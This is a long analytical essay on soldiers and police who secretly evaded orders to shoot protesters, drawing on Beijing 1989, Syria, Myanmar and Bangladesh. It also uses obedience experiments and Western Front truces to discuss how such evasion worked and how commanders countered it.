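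Wang Yongli, who rode in with the 38th, described the shooting to Jacobs and Buckley. Civilians threw bricks and bottles and attacked vehicles with iron bars. The soldiers, shaking with fear and rage, first fired into the air. At some point they lowered their rifles and fired into the crowd, though he said "no one said to shoot". His testimony is believable because it does not excuse the soldiers. It also shows that a first volley fired high is poor evidence of where soldiers will aim the next one. The troops also fired at apartment blocks along the avenue, so even a bullet that cleared the crowd could have hit someone at a window.

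One soldier in the 40th Group Army, which came from the north-east, recalled its commander begging the men beforehand to raise their muzzles by an inch whatever happened. On a rifle about 90 centimetres long, raising the muzzle by a Chinese inch (3.3 centimetres) tilts it by about two degrees, enough to lift a shot by 1.8 metres at a range of 50 metres. An officially published memoir by the 40th's chief of staff partly supports this single account. He wrote that he told a relief column to fire into the air and then, if the crowd stayed, at the ground, but never at people.

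Men who fired high on such instructions were giving warning fire. Wu Renhua found no specific case of the 40th killing anyone. The instructions may have worked, but the 40th's main task was to hold road junctions away from the square, and deaths at those junctions may have gone unrecorded.

### Xu Feng and the silent radio

The 116th Division of the 39th Group Army was supposed to reach the square from the east. Li Xiaoming, a young radar officer in the division, described what happened in an interview, *Living with the shame* (Wang, 2003). On 3 June the division's commander, Xu Feng, scouted the city in civilian clothes. When he came back, he walked straight to the radio car and said he could not get through or receive any orders. This puzzled a battalion commander, whom Li called rather simple-minded, because his own signalman had received a message asking where the 116th was. The division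 then drove round and round outside the city.

Li's story has become more definite over time. In the earliest of these interviews he said that Xu Feng "might have seen and heard more" than his men about the killing. In 2014 Jacobs and Buckley reported, apparently from Li, that the commander had learned of the bloodshed and then pretended that his radio was broken. In an interview in the Taipei Times (2025), Li said that Xu Feng had returned saying he had seen soldiers fire at protesters. Li believed that Xu Feng had suffered a crisis of conscience.

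Li never claimed that Xu Feng had explained himself, so the motive is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the route was open and other radios in the division worked. But Xu Feng could also have feared blame or a clash with other troops. Li himself had taken extra ammunition in case the division had to fight the 38th.

Xu Feng held back only part of his division. Its 347th Regiment reached the square on time, with bayonets fixed, and took part in the clearance. Both of the regiment's leaders later became generals.

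The delay kept the rest of the division out of the first night's shooting but did not make its soldiers unwilling to shoot. They entered on 5 June, and some fired at buildings from which people were shouting "Fascists!" One man told Li that he had emptied a magazine of about 20 rounds at people in the street while rescuing a company that a crowd had surrounded.

### The 28th Group Army at Muxidi

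The 28th Group Army stopped in full view at Muxidi, a neighbourhood on the western avenue. Most of what historians know about this comes from Wu Renhua's research. The army arrived at about seven in the morning on 4 June, hours after the 38th had shot its way through. Thousands of people surrounded the vehicles and told the soldiers about the killing. The soldiers did not believe them, so young men ran to a nearby hospital and brought back bloodstained clothes.

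Discipline then collapsed, and some soldiers tore off their insignia or threw their rifles into the moat. From about ten o'clock people set fire to the vehicles, and the troops did not stop them. The fires destroyed 74 vehicles, including 31 armoured ones. At about 12.30 p.m. an order came over a helicopter's loudspeaker to hit back at anyone who blocked the army. The 28th still did not advance, and by 5 p.m. it had withdrawn.

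It is harder to say how much of this its commander, He Yanran, intended, because a crowd really was in the way. The best-known evidence of intent is a story that he joked with his political commissar about which of them would face a court-martial. The story comes from a later speech by Liu Yazhou, a military commissar and popular writer, whose claims call for some caution. Liu also said that Xu Qinxian had refused his order because it lacked the signature of Zhao Ziyang, the party leader who opposed martial law, but according to Torigian, Xu told the court only that he would have liked the order in writing because he had a poor memory. The strongest evidence that He Yanran intended the delay is that his army stayed put after the helicopter had removed any doubt about its orders, which came close to open refusal.

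Other stories about the 28th were probably rumour. The Harvard Crimson reported that week that the 28th had exchanged fire with the 27th Group Army, but Jacobs and Buckley found in internal army documents that units did not fight one another. The same article described a crowd at Muxidi welcoming soldiers who said they belonged to the 38th and calling for revenge on the 27th. People had heard about Xu Qinxian and assumed that his army, the 38th, was on their side, although it had shot its way through Muxidi.

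### What happened to the officers

| Commander | What he did | Where his troops went | His punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Qinxian, 38th Group Army | Refused to lead, but passed on the order | Reached the square at 1.30 a.m. on 4 June | Five years in prison |
| Xu Feng, 116th Division | Said he could not receive orders | One regiment arrived on time, the rest on 5 June | Forced out into a civilian job |
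| He Yanran, 28th Group Army | Did not force a way through the crowd | Stuck at Muxidi until the afternoon of 4 June | Demoted to a provincial post |

Xu Qinxian received by far the heaviest punishment, although he delayed no troops. Superiors would easily have noticed a missing division, but they would have struggled to prove that its commander was late on purpose. The army treated He Yanran's conduct as poor execution of an order and spread the blame across his headquarters, where five other senior officers also lost their posts. In terms of Feaver's theory of shirking, slow-walking made severe punishment less likely even after detection.

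Three officers are too few to establish a rule. Also, Xu Qinxian refused before the operation began, when Yang Shangkun had most reason to make an example of him. Li's claim that the commander of the 39th Group Army was in effect demoted for lack of vigour looks doubtful, because he was later promoted to lieutenant general.

### Whether delay saved lives

The delays did not save the protest in the square. The leadership had sent several armies along each main route and hidden others in buildings around the square, so it could do without the 28th and most of the 116th. Other units took their place, much as other policemen did the killing at Józefów.

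But many victims died in the streets on the way, where deaths depended on which column met which crowd. The 28th Army probably saved lives there. Thousands of people surrounded it, vehicles were burning, and it had been ordered to hit back. Troops elsewhere had opened fire in similar circumstances. Nobody can say how many people would have died if it had opened fire, and it arrived too late to prevent any of the previous night's killing.

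The case for Xu Feng is weaker. Li said that by the time the division was circling the city, nobody was left on the streets to block it. If so, it could have driven in without shooting many people, though its soldiers might still have killed people around the square that night, as other troops did.

Xu Qinxian's refusal may even have led to more deaths. Jacobs and Buckley write that it increased the leaders' fear of a divided military and prompted them to mobilise a huge number of troops. In his notes from 18 May, Xu mentioned a plan to deploy 50,000 troops, about a quarter of Wu Renhua's final count. But the crowds that stopped the army on 20 May gave the leaders another strong reason to send more.

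### One commander and thousands of rifles

If one man in the 38th's column deliberately missed, the crowd faced one fewer rifle out of 10,800. For half the column to do the same, more than 5,000 men would have had to make that choice separately, each beside comrades who might notice. Soldiers in a stalled division do not have to make any choice, because they can follow the lorry in front and obey their commander without knowing that he is disobeying his own. Xu Feng's battalion commander, for example, was puzzled by the delay even as he took part in it.

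Keeping a unit away can also save more people than having the same number of soldiers fire high. Suppose ten bullets fly towards a man in a dense crowd, each with a 20 percent chance of hitting him. His risk of being hit is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If half of the soldiers miss on purpose, five bullets still fly towards him and his risk is 67 percent, only a quarter lower. If half of the units stay away instead, and nobody replaces them, half of the crowds face no bullets and the average risk falls by half, to about 45 percent. The advantage almost disappears when the fire is light, because few people would be hit more than once.

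Too few soldiers have described their part in the Beijing operation for anyone to compare the two kinds of conduct by counting cases. In *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’*, Wu (2017) knew of only two who had come forward as of 2016. Even with the men Jacobs and Buckley interviewed, the total is a handful out of 200,000. Soldiers who secretly fired high could have been common or almost absent, whereas a division that arrived late leaves far more evidence.

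That visibility also limits how long a commander can delay, because he has to keep up his excuse for as long as his troops are missing. Xu Feng delayed until six in the morning on 5 June, when the 38th's director of operations arrived on a vehicle with a mounted machine gun and led the division into the city.

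## Syria, Myanmar and Bangladesh: soldiers' testimony since 2011

Researchers studying crackdowns since 2011 have reached, often within months, many more of the people ordered to shoot than historians have found for Beijing. In Syria, most of a group of 63 defectors said they had fired in the air or at protesters' feet to avoid killing anyone. This is probably the largest set of such claims in any of these cases, but all the witnesses had left their units, and none could easily prove where he had aimed.

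### What the Syrian defectors said

Protests broke out in the southern Syrian city of Daraa in March 2011, after intelligence agents arrested and tortured 15 schoolchildren. By early December, according to the UN, more than 4,000 people had died in the crackdown. Human Rights Watch interviewed 63 defectors from the army and the intelligence agencies for its report *By All Means Necessary* (2011). Most were conscripts, and 14 had been officers. The interviews took place in neighbouring countries between May and November.

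| What the defectors reported | How many of the 63 |
|---|---|
| Standing orders to stop the protests "by all means necessary" | All |
| Direct orders on the spot to open fire | "About half", or "more than half" in another passage |
| Firing in the air or at people's feet to avoid killing them | "Most", with no number |
| A conviction that refusing orders meant death | "Virtually all" |
| Seeing an officer or agent kill a soldier for refusing orders | 8 |
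| Detention for refusing orders or contradicting official claims | 3 |

"Most" of 63 would be at least 32, but the word may refer only to the defectors who had received direct orders to fire, in which case the number could be as low as 17.

Aiming at the feet still hits people, so it also differs from deliberate missing. A soldier whom Human Rights Watch calls "Hisham" (all the names are pseudonyms) said his company shot at protesters' feet when the captain ordered it to fire, and that about 20 people were injured. Another soldier, "Fouad", said he had fired in the air many times because he knew the people in front of him were not terrorists. "Hani", from Air Force Intelligence, described what was probably warning fire. His unit shot in the air first, and a colonel ordered direct fire only after the crowd refused to disperse.

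The best evidence of restraint may be the account of a soldier, "Jamal", although he did not describe any. He said that 35 soldiers and about 50 intelligence agents, with a machine gun mounted on a jeep, opened fire on some 1,500 protesters less than 100 metres away. Five people were hit. If each of the 85 men had fired just one round, that would be about six casualties per 100 rounds, less than a third of the rate at Kent State, where the crowd was smaller. Either few of the men fired, many fired wide, or Jamal did not see most of the wounded.

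In July 2011 Human Rights Watch (2011) had already published the accounts of 12 defectors, five of whom reported explicit orders to shoot at protesters. At least two of these interviews reappear in the December report, so the two totals cannot be added. One of the 12, a conscript in the Presidential Guard, said that officers shouted "fire!" when his group was about five metres from the demonstrators. He and four others threw their weapons to the crowd and ran to join it. Missing on purpose without being noticed would have been very difficult at that range, since tilting a rifle three degrees lifts a bullet only 26 centimetres over five metres.

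Like Human Rights Watch, a UN commission of inquiry concluded in November 2011 that Syrian forces had committed crimes against humanity. This supports the defectors' accounts of their orders, but it does not show where any of them aimed.

### Soldiers shot by their own side

Several defectors said officers and intelligence agents watched the conscripts from behind. The clearest account of a soldier being killed for deliberately missing comes from "Habib", who served in the 65th Brigade. Around 14 April, in Douma near Damascus, a colonel ordered the men to shoot directly at protesters. He noticed that Yusuf Musa Krad, a 21-year-old conscript next to Habib, was firing only in the air. The colonel told an intelligence officer, who pointed Krad out to a sniper on a roof. The sniper shot Krad twice in the head. Habib said state television showed the body the next day and blamed terrorists.

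In other accounts, firing high was safer than refusing openly. "Ibrahim", a sergeant, described a line of about 100 soldiers at al-Herak in August. Some fired in the air, others fired at the protesters, and a couple dropped their guns. Agents standing 15 to 20 metres behind shot at those who had dropped their guns and killed at least three soldiers. Ibrahim did not mention the agents shooting anyone for firing high. When "Said", a tank commander, told his crew to shoot in the air, an agent noticed but only warned him to stop.

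The watchers also made mistakes, because from behind they could not tell a soldier who had run out of ammunition from one who was holding fire. "Osama" said that an agent shot the soldier next to him in the stomach when that soldier had run out and was waiting for more.

Even a sniper with orders to shoot disobedient soldiers may have secretly disobeyed. "Ghassan", a lieutenant colonel, traced the shots that had killed two soldiers to a rooftop and found a sniper who had once served under him. The sniper said he had orders to fire at soldiers who would not shoot protesters, but was trying not to hit anyone from his old brigade. The two dead men were from a different brigade, which fits his account. However, he was talking to an officer of his old brigade who had just caught him, so he would probably have said the same thing if it were false.

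### Police who stayed in Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. By early March, about 600 police officers had joined the civil disobedience movement, less than 1 percent of a force of 80,000 to 100,000. Some had openly refused orders before they left. According to Malaysiakini's *‘Shoot till they are dead’*, a lance corporal named Tha Peng refused an order to fire his submachine gun at protesters on 27 February. When an officer phoned the next day to ask whether he would shoot, he refused again and resigned. A 24-year-old policewoman who fled to India told Frontier Myanmar that she "did not dare to shoot". It is unclear from her words whether she told her superiors.

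*Police under the military coup in Myanmar* (Kyed 2021) is a rare account of people who disliked their orders but stayed. Kyed's anonymous co-researchers spoke by telephone with two police officers and four officers' wives. One of the officers gathered information on protesters in the Sagaing region and reported every day to an army major. Over tea one day, the major suddenly told him to "just shoot and crack down the protesters". The officer replied that his station had no rubber bullets or tear gas, only live rounds, and that people would not tolerate violence. He asked to handle the protesters in his own way, then persuaded them, including some of his relatives, to march in groups of no more than 50.

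He told the major fairly openly that he did not want to shoot, but he hid his reason, which was that he condemned the coup. The wife of a corporal in Kachin State said that police there secretly met protest leaders and agreed where and when people would demonstrate, so that the police would not have to carry out their instructions to fire. This could save lives more reliably than deliberate missing, which does not stop a willing shooter standing beside the reluctant one. It may also have suited the junta, because the protests became easier to avoid and ignore.

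All six interviewees denied that they or their husbands had beaten or shot peaceful protesters. They were close acquaintances of the researchers, none came from a riot unit, and the wives had to rely on what their husbands told them. Kyed warns against generalising from them. But the interviewees had less to gain from their stories than a defector seeking asylum, and they took a risk by telling them over an insecure telephone line.

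Deserters also said that the men who beat and shot protesters were soldiers in police uniform, citing their incorrect belts and arm badges. In Petrograd, a similar story about disguised gendarmes had shifted the blame from soldiers to police. The Myanmar story may be partly true, but it cannot explain a video from Dawei that Amnesty International verified. In it, a soldier apparently lends his rifle to a police officer, who crouches, aims and fires. The officers around him celebrate.

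### Hlaing Tharyar and the limits of phone video

On 14 March 2021, soldiers and police killed at least 65 protesters and bystanders in Hlaing Tharyar, an industrial township of Yangon. Human Rights Watch interviewed six witnesses and verified 13 videos and 31 photographs. The security forces surrounded the protesters before most of the shooting, and all six witnesses said the forces also fired at people trying to reach the wounded. In a clip of riot police preparing to advance on the protesters, one officer says he will "show no mercy". Clearly, not all of these men were trying to avoid killing, but the death toll cannot show whether others in the same force deliberately aimed high.

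The most revealing video comes from a bridge overlooking the township. Someone off camera says "Just shoot them in the head" while two policemen point their rifles towards the protesters. Gunshots follow, and the same person shouts at the men to shoot. The camera does not show those shots, so even here viewers cannot tell whether the two policemen fired or where their bullets went.

Video is much better evidence of who was present and when. Investigators matched landmarks with satellite images and worked out the time of day from the length and angle of shadows. They can also identify a unit from its insignia and tell single shots from automatic fire by the sound. For another shooting in Myanmar, Human Rights Watch (2021) used footage of what appeared to be exit holes in a rubbish bin, and of the way people were sheltering, to show that the gunfire came from the direction of parked military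 vehicles. The holes also show that at least one bullet passed well below the rooftops.

A phone can rarely record a small change in aim. Suppose someone films a soldier from the side at 50 metres, in high definition (1,920 pixels across) and without zoom. If the lens has a 65-degree field of view, the picture covers about 64 metres at that distance, so each metre spans about 30 pixels. Tilting a 90-centimetre rifle by three degrees raises the muzzle by 4.7 centimetres relative to the butt, which is less than 1.5 pixels. Most people filming are in the crowd, where they see the rifle end-on, and many are running.

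The footage from Dawei is clearer because it shows a man taking his time to aim and his colleagues celebrating afterwards. A soldier who secretly meant to miss would try to look much the same as he fired, and he might join in the celebration.

### Who is missing from the testimony

Defectors are a poor sample for estimating how many soldiers missed on purpose. Suppose that 10,000 soldiers face crowds and 1,000 of them deliberately miss. If 5 percent of those 1,000 later flee, but only 1 percent of the others do, the defectors will include 50 who missed on purpose and 90 who did not. If half of the 90 falsely say that they did, 95 of the 140 defectors, or 68 percent, will claim to have missed on purpose, although only 10 percent of the soldiers did so.

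The selection could also work in the opposite direction. A soldier who fires over every crowd unnoticed has less reason to flee than one whose officers force him to kill. The first soldier may serve out his time and never speak to an investigator, and Krad could not testify either.

The Syrian defectors had a legal reason to deny killing anyone, in addition to the usual ones. Human Rights Watch warned in its July release that those who deliberately killed peaceful protesters would face prosecution. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier may have a defence if he acted under threat of imminent death and did not intend to cause greater harm than he was trying to avoid. Saying that officers shot men who refused, and that he had aimed at people's feet, would help him on both points. Defecting can also change how a soldier sees his earlier conduct. *Soldier Defections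 in Myanmar*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, describes research on how defection became a strategy of the resistance and transformed soldiers morally and politically.

For its December report, Human Rights Watch questioned the defectors separately and at length, and left out several accounts that lacked first-hand detail. It also interviewed dozens of other witnesses, and some of the defectors confirmed killings in Daraa that it had already documented from other sources. These checks are a good way to confirm the date of a shooting, the unit involved and often the commander's order, but a poor way to confirm where one man aimed, because the person next to him was looking at the crowd or at his own sights.

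A defector's testimony about other soldiers is therefore more useful than his testimony about himself. Habib gained little by saying that Krad had fired in the air, and Ibrahim gained little by saying that some men in his line had done so while others shot at people. Habib also admitted that in his unit "we killed eight people in 15 minutes". But he is the only source for the account of Krad's death, and the report calls him an officer in one passage and a conscript in another. Readers cannot tell whether this is an editing error or two men share a pseudonym.

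### Bangladesh's reluctant army

In July 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against a quota that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of fighters in the 1971 war of independence. The protests grew into an uprising, and on 5 August the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country. The UN human rights office sent investigators at the invitation of the new interim government. Its report, *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), estimates that as many as 1,400 people died. The health ministry had recorded 841 deaths. The investigators compared the ministry's data with other lists and removed duplicates, but they did not verify each death.

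Forensic doctors in Dhaka examined 130 of the dead and attributed 66 percent of the deaths to military rifles and 12 percent to shotguns loaded with metal pellets. If the same shares held for all 1,400, weapons typical of the security forces killed about 1,090 people. The police and two paramilitary forces (the Rapid Action Battalion and the border guards) did much of the shooting. A senior security official said of the militarised agencies, "They shoot differently: one bullet, one man dead."

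Bangladesh's government deployed 27,000 soldiers from 20 July. In at least three cases they fired at protesters who posed no threat, and they unlawfully killed at least one person. Even soldiers who never fired could make it easier for others to kill, because soldiers protected the police from counterattack while the police shot at crowds. On 20 and 21 July, police and the Rapid Action Battalion killed and injured scores of people while clearing a highway with this protection.

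On 3 August, at a large meeting, junior officers told the army chief, General Wakar-uz-Zaman, that they did not want to shoot at protesters. They said this openly while Hasina was still in power, which makes their reluctance credible. But the witnesses who described the meeting to OHCHR did so after her fall, when the army had good reason to stress its reluctance. The army provided no written information, and the investigators could not arrange a meeting with its leaders.

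What happened next is harder to classify. Late on 4 August, the army chief and other security officials assured Hasina that they could hold Dhaka against a mass march planned for the next day. They agreed that the army and border guards would help the police block the marchers, by force if necessary. On 5 August the police fired on people in many places and killed many, but the soldiers and border guards mostly stood by and let the crowds pass. By late morning the army chief had told Hasina that his men could not keep protesters from her residence.

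If he had already decided to let the marchers through when he reassured her, the head of the army hid his non-compliance for about half a day. He may instead have meant what he said and found out in the morning that his troops would not shoot, or that the crowds were too large to stop. The soldiers in the streets may have been disobeying the plan or obeying newer orders from their own commanders. Some soldiers did shoot at protesters that day, near Jamuna Future Park, a shopping centre in Dhaka.

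## What made hidden non-compliance possible and how commanders countered it

Whether a soldier can disobey in secret depends on circumstances he mostly cannot choose, such as where his officer stands and who else is firing. The table compares ten groups of soldiers and police by five of these circumstances. It leaves out cases where the orders are in doubt, such as Kent State and Bangladesh.

| Group | Could anyone see one man's aim? | Could others replace him? | How close were the victims? | Penalty if caught | Did comrades cover for him? |
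|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Front trenches, 1914–18 | Not from headquarters | Partly, by artillery | Foreign enemies, 100 to 400 yards away | Court-martial for open truces | Yes, whole battalions |
| Petrograd, 1917 | Sometimes | Yes | Fellow Russians, across a street or square | Arrest | Yes, by the second night |
| Amritsar, 1919 | Yes, the commander stood nearby | Yes | Strangers in a walled ground | Unknown | No sign of it |
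| Second World War infantry | Rarely | Partly | Foreign enemies, often out of sight | Unclear | Unclear |
| Józefów, 1942 | Yes, at half a metre | Yes, completely | Foreign civilians, within reach | Mostly insults | Some did, others mocked him |
| East German border | By his partner, in part | By his partner or the next pair | Fellow Germans, about 40 to 150 metres away | Military prison, or so guards feared | Risky to rely on |
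| Beijing soldiers, 1989 | Hardly | Yes, by thousands | Fellow Chinese, across a street | Unknown | Unknown |
| Beijing commanders, 1989 | The delay was visible, the motive was not | Yes, by other units | Fellow Chinese, kept at a distance | Demotion or loss of post | Many did not know they were helping |
| Syria, 2011 | Yes, by watchers behind | Yes | Fellow Syrians, often under 100 metres away | Sometimes death | Dangerous to rely on |
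| Local police in Myanmar, 2021 | Superiors relied on reports | Yes, by soldiers | Neighbours and relatives | Unclear | Yes, and so did protest leaders |

Deliberate missing appears mostly where nobody could easily see one man's aim and where refusing openly was dangerous. At Józefów, where a sergeant could see whose victim was still alive, most evaders stayed away from the firing squads rather than missing on purpose. Evasion had the best chance of saving lives where no willing shooter was ready to take over, as when police in Myanmar agreed with protest leaders to avoid each other.

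Some cases don't fit this pattern. Syrian conscripts fired high even though a watcher could have them killed for it, probably because throwing down a rifle was even more dangerous. Some of the policemen at Józefów hid their evasion from a commander who would have excused them. Social closeness is the least reliable of the five factors, since East German guards and the Chinese 38th Group Army shot their own countrymen.

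Several of these circumstances change together from case to case, so the table cannot show which mattered most. It also omits soldiers whose disobedience never became known. Experiments avoid both problems because researchers can change one circumstance at a time and record what each person does.

### Orders by telephone

In his obedience experiments, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram tested what happens when the person giving orders cannot see the person carrying them out. An experimenter told each subject to give a "learner" in another room a stronger electric shock after every mistake, in thirty steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. When the experimenter sat a few feet away, 26 of 40 subjects (65 percent) went all the way to 450 volts. When the experimenter left the laboratory and gave orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 did.

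In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets and put this figure at 22.5 percent. Other accounts give 20.5 percent, but that would be 8.2 of the 40 participants.

When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, several of Milgram's subjects continued but gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. Some assured him that they were raising the voltage while they repeatedly pressed the lowest switch. This resembles a soldier firing over a crowd and reporting that he fired on it. Milgram thought the subjects found this easier than openly defying authority. He gave no number beyond "several", so the experiment shows that people disobey in this way but not how often.

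Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes subjects who, even with the experimenter in the room, touched the switches gingerly and gave the briefest shock possible. They later stressed that they had asserted their humanity. The orders specified the voltage, so a subject could shorten the shock and still appear to obey.

Giving orders by telephone made cheating hard to detect and also spared the subject from having to defy someone to his face. The 31 people who did not obey fully include some who openly refused, so the fall in full obedience from 65 to 22.5 percent does not measure hidden non-compliance. When the experimenter came back into the room, he could often get a disobedient subject to continue.

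The effect of distance is also smaller in other comparisons. When the experimenter left recorded instructions, 15 of 40 subjects obeyed to the end. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that 33 percent of subjects obeyed fully when the experimenter had left, compared with 46 percent when he had stayed. His absence still predicted lower obedience after they adjusted for other differences between the versions.

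The Polish psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb tested the effect of distance more carefully by randomly assigning 160 people to four room arrangements. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that 69 of 80 people obeyed every order when the experimenter was in the room, and 59 of 80 did when he was elsewhere. Chance alone could produce a gap almost that large. The psychologists stopped the experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons, so many of the people who obeyed might have refused later.

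### Real shocks and officer cadets

Emilie Caspar, who studies obedience at Ghent University, uses real shocks, so her subjects do not have to believe a cover story. In her earlier experiments, 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed, and only 21 of those were trying to spare the other person.

Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, describes a version she designed to produce more refusals. She recruited 180 volunteers in pairs who took turns giving and receiving mildly painful shocks. The person giving the shocks sat alone, heard recorded orders through headphones and watched the other person's hand twitch on a screen. Of the 96 orders, 64 were to give a shock.

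Volunteers who heard no reason for the experiment refused 43 percent of the orders to give a shock, compared with 20 percent among those who heard a scientific reason. Paying €0.05 for each shock lowered the refusal rate from 45 to 25 percent. Armies can give soldiers a cause and a reward much more easily than they can monitor where each soldier aims.

Caspar's equipment recorded every button these volunteers pressed, so they did not deceive anyone. But they did not have to argue with anyone either, because the recorded voice went on to the next order. Her results therefore show how often people refuse when refusing is easy, which is quite different from both a soldier's open refusal and his deliberate miss.

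Soldiers may also differ from students. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) gave similar orders to 53 officer cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy and 56 civilians. In the two parts of the experiment, 62 and 66 percent of the cadets refused to give a shock in at least a tenth of the trials, a small difference from the 75 and 71 percent of civilians who did. The researchers had told everyone that they were free to refuse, because nobody in their pilot studies had done so. The cadets' earnings also went to charity, which gave them a respectable reason to press the button.

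There are stronger objections to drawing conclusions about soldiers from laboratory experiments. Milgram pointed out that his experimenter could not punish or reward anyone and would be expected to have much less authority than a general. Haslam and colleagues note that many of Milgram's subjects apparently doubted that the set-up was real, and that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press them to continue. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, argues that Milgram selectively reported his results to support a bleak view of human nature, though it accepts that they show that situations influence behaviour. Caspar says she has little evidence that her method predicts obedience in real life.

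Laboratory experiments also usually omit the possibility that someone else will do the harm a subject avoids doing. When a subject in Milgram's experiment secretly pressed the lowest switch, nobody else gave the learner the stronger shock, but a soldier who aims high can't be sure that another soldier won't hit the target. The experiments make it plausible that people cheat more when nobody is watching, but their percentages should not be applied to a firing line.

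### How the trench truces worked

In Caspar's experiment, people who gave shocks second tended to treat their partner much as the partner had treated them (a correlation of 0.51). Soldiers on the Western Front built a system of truces on similar reciprocity. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth studied it through the diaries, letters and memoirs of men from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Axelrod uses Ashworth's evidence in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation* to explain why the truces lasted.

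At first men arranged truces openly, by shouting or signalling across no man's land. Commanders court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and open truces became rare. Soldiers then kept the peace without saying anything. In one sector a British gun fired at the same spot punctually at seven every evening, and some Germans crept out beforehand to watch the shell burst. A book published in 1916 describes the German method as a "tactful blend of constant firing and bad shooting".

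Officers at headquarters took this routine for aggression, but the men opposite understood that it was harmless. They could tell deliberate missing from poor aim because they saw it every day for weeks, whereas a single volley over a crowd gives too little evidence to judge. German snipers also showed that their restraint was deliberate by firing at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it.

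Axelrod treats two battalions facing each other as players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better today by attacking but both do worse if both attack. Suppose a day of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and a day of mutual attack is worth 1. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets 5. If the victim then retaliates for good, and *w* is the chance that the same units will still face each other the next day, restraint pays when

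3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is at least 0.5. Units in static trenches expected to meet the same enemy tomorrow, unlike an army on the move. Battalions also changed places about every eight days, but the men leaving explained the local arrangements to the men arriving.

The values in this example are invented, and the model's assumption that soldiers would have liked to hurt an enemy who was leaving them alone may be wrong. When a German salvo interrupted one truce, a soldier from a Saxon unit climbed onto his parapet, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. A soldier like him may have held his fire even without the threat of retaliation. Engen adds that informal ceasefires had as much to do with not wanting to die for no reason as with not wanting to kill.

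Comrades cooperated with a man who deliberately missed because it made them safer. In one sector, the Germans fired back three rifle grenades for every one they received, so a man who shot to kill endangered everybody near him. At Józefów, by contrast, every man who evaded the shooting left more of it to the rest. When a soldier faces an unarmed crowd, his comrades gain or lose little if he misses, so neither their help nor their hostility is certain.

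Senior officers could not easily tell who was shooting to kill, and the proof they asked for was often easy to fake. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land.

Raids were much harder to fake. Commanders ordered parties of 10 to 200 men into the enemy's trenches to kill or capture people. Headquarters could tell whether a raid had taken place, because a successful one brought back prisoners and a failed one left casualties. The other side then retaliated unpredictably, and men wanted revenge for dead friends. According to Axelrod, the British command had started the raids partly to show its French allies that it was doing its share. The raids destroyed the truces, though the command didn't really understand that this was happening.

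### Watching and threatening the men who fire

Experiments on distance suggest that putting an officer close behind the line raises compliance. He can also correct bad aim, but only while he is watching. An officer who divides his attention equally among 20 men watches each of them 5 percent of the time. If each man fires 33 rounds, as Dyer's troops did at Amritsar, the chance that the officer sees a given man fire at least once is 1 − 0.95³³, or 82 percent, compared with about 10 percent if each man fires only two rounds. Supervision therefore works best in long, deliberate shootings, and even then the officer must notice a rifle tilted by only a few degrees.

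Some commanders post units behind the line to shoot men who hold back. Stalin's Order No. 227 of July 1942 told Soviet armies to place blocking detachments behind unsteady divisions and have them shoot soldiers who panicked or ran. A blocking detachment can see a man run away much more easily than it can tell whether he is trying to hit anyone.

Suppose watchers kill every man who drops his rifle but notice and kill only one in 50 of those who fire high. Most reluctant men would then fire high, so the threat would increase apparent obedience more than real obedience. The method also depends on the watchers' own obedience, which was in doubt in at least one Syrian case.

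East German commanders announced each pair of guards just before the shift. This practice probably raises compliance too, but it does not ease guilt.

### Choosing who does the shooting

Commanders can also pick soldiers who feel little connection to the crowd. One of Milgram's variations supports this. When the learner was a friend or relative of the subject, 3 of 20 people went to 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 when he was a stranger. Bringing in troops from another region or ethnic group should therefore raise compliance, since fewer of them will have friends or relatives in the crowd. They may also find it harder to talk to the crowd the way the soldiers in Petrograd did.

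Whether a soldier faces a friend or a stranger matters much more than whether a stranger comes from the same province. Beijing shows how weak the effect of province can be. The 38th Group Army, based fairly near the city, did some of the worst killing, while the appeal to fire high came from the 40th, from the distant north-east.

If locally recruited troops were found to defect more often, we still would not know whether they also deliberately miss more often. They might do both, or they might defect because they had no safe way to miss.

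Weapons that need few men make it easier for a commander to find enough willing soldiers. Suppose that 30 of 100 soldiers are willing to fire into a crowd. A commander who needs 60 riflemen doesn't have enough willing men, but one who needs a machine-gun crew of three has ten times as many as he needs. If he picks three men at random, the chance that all of them are willing is less than 3 percent, so he still has to know who is willing, or ask for volunteers, as officers of Reserve Police Battalion 101 often did after Józefów.

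A crew weapon may not require three willing men, because only one of them pulls the trigger. In Milgram's obedience experiments, 37 of 40 subjects continued to the end when someone else gave the shocks. A man who carries ammunition or feeds the belt is in a similar position. Crew weapons may therefore raise compliance partly by easing the guilt of most of the crew. But a single gunner who secretly aims high takes away a large share of the unit's fire.

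In a common firing squad practice, someone loads one of the rifles with a blank without telling the shooters which one. In a squad of five, each man can then tell himself that there is a 20 percent chance he killed nobody. But a blank usually kicks less than a live round, so an experienced shooter may feel whether he fired one.

The blank round in a firing squad mainly eases guilt. It does not stop a soldier from missing, and it may help him hide a miss. If four live rounds leave only three wounds, the officer knows that somebody missed. But unless the officer knows which rifle held the blank, the man who missed can claim that he fired it.

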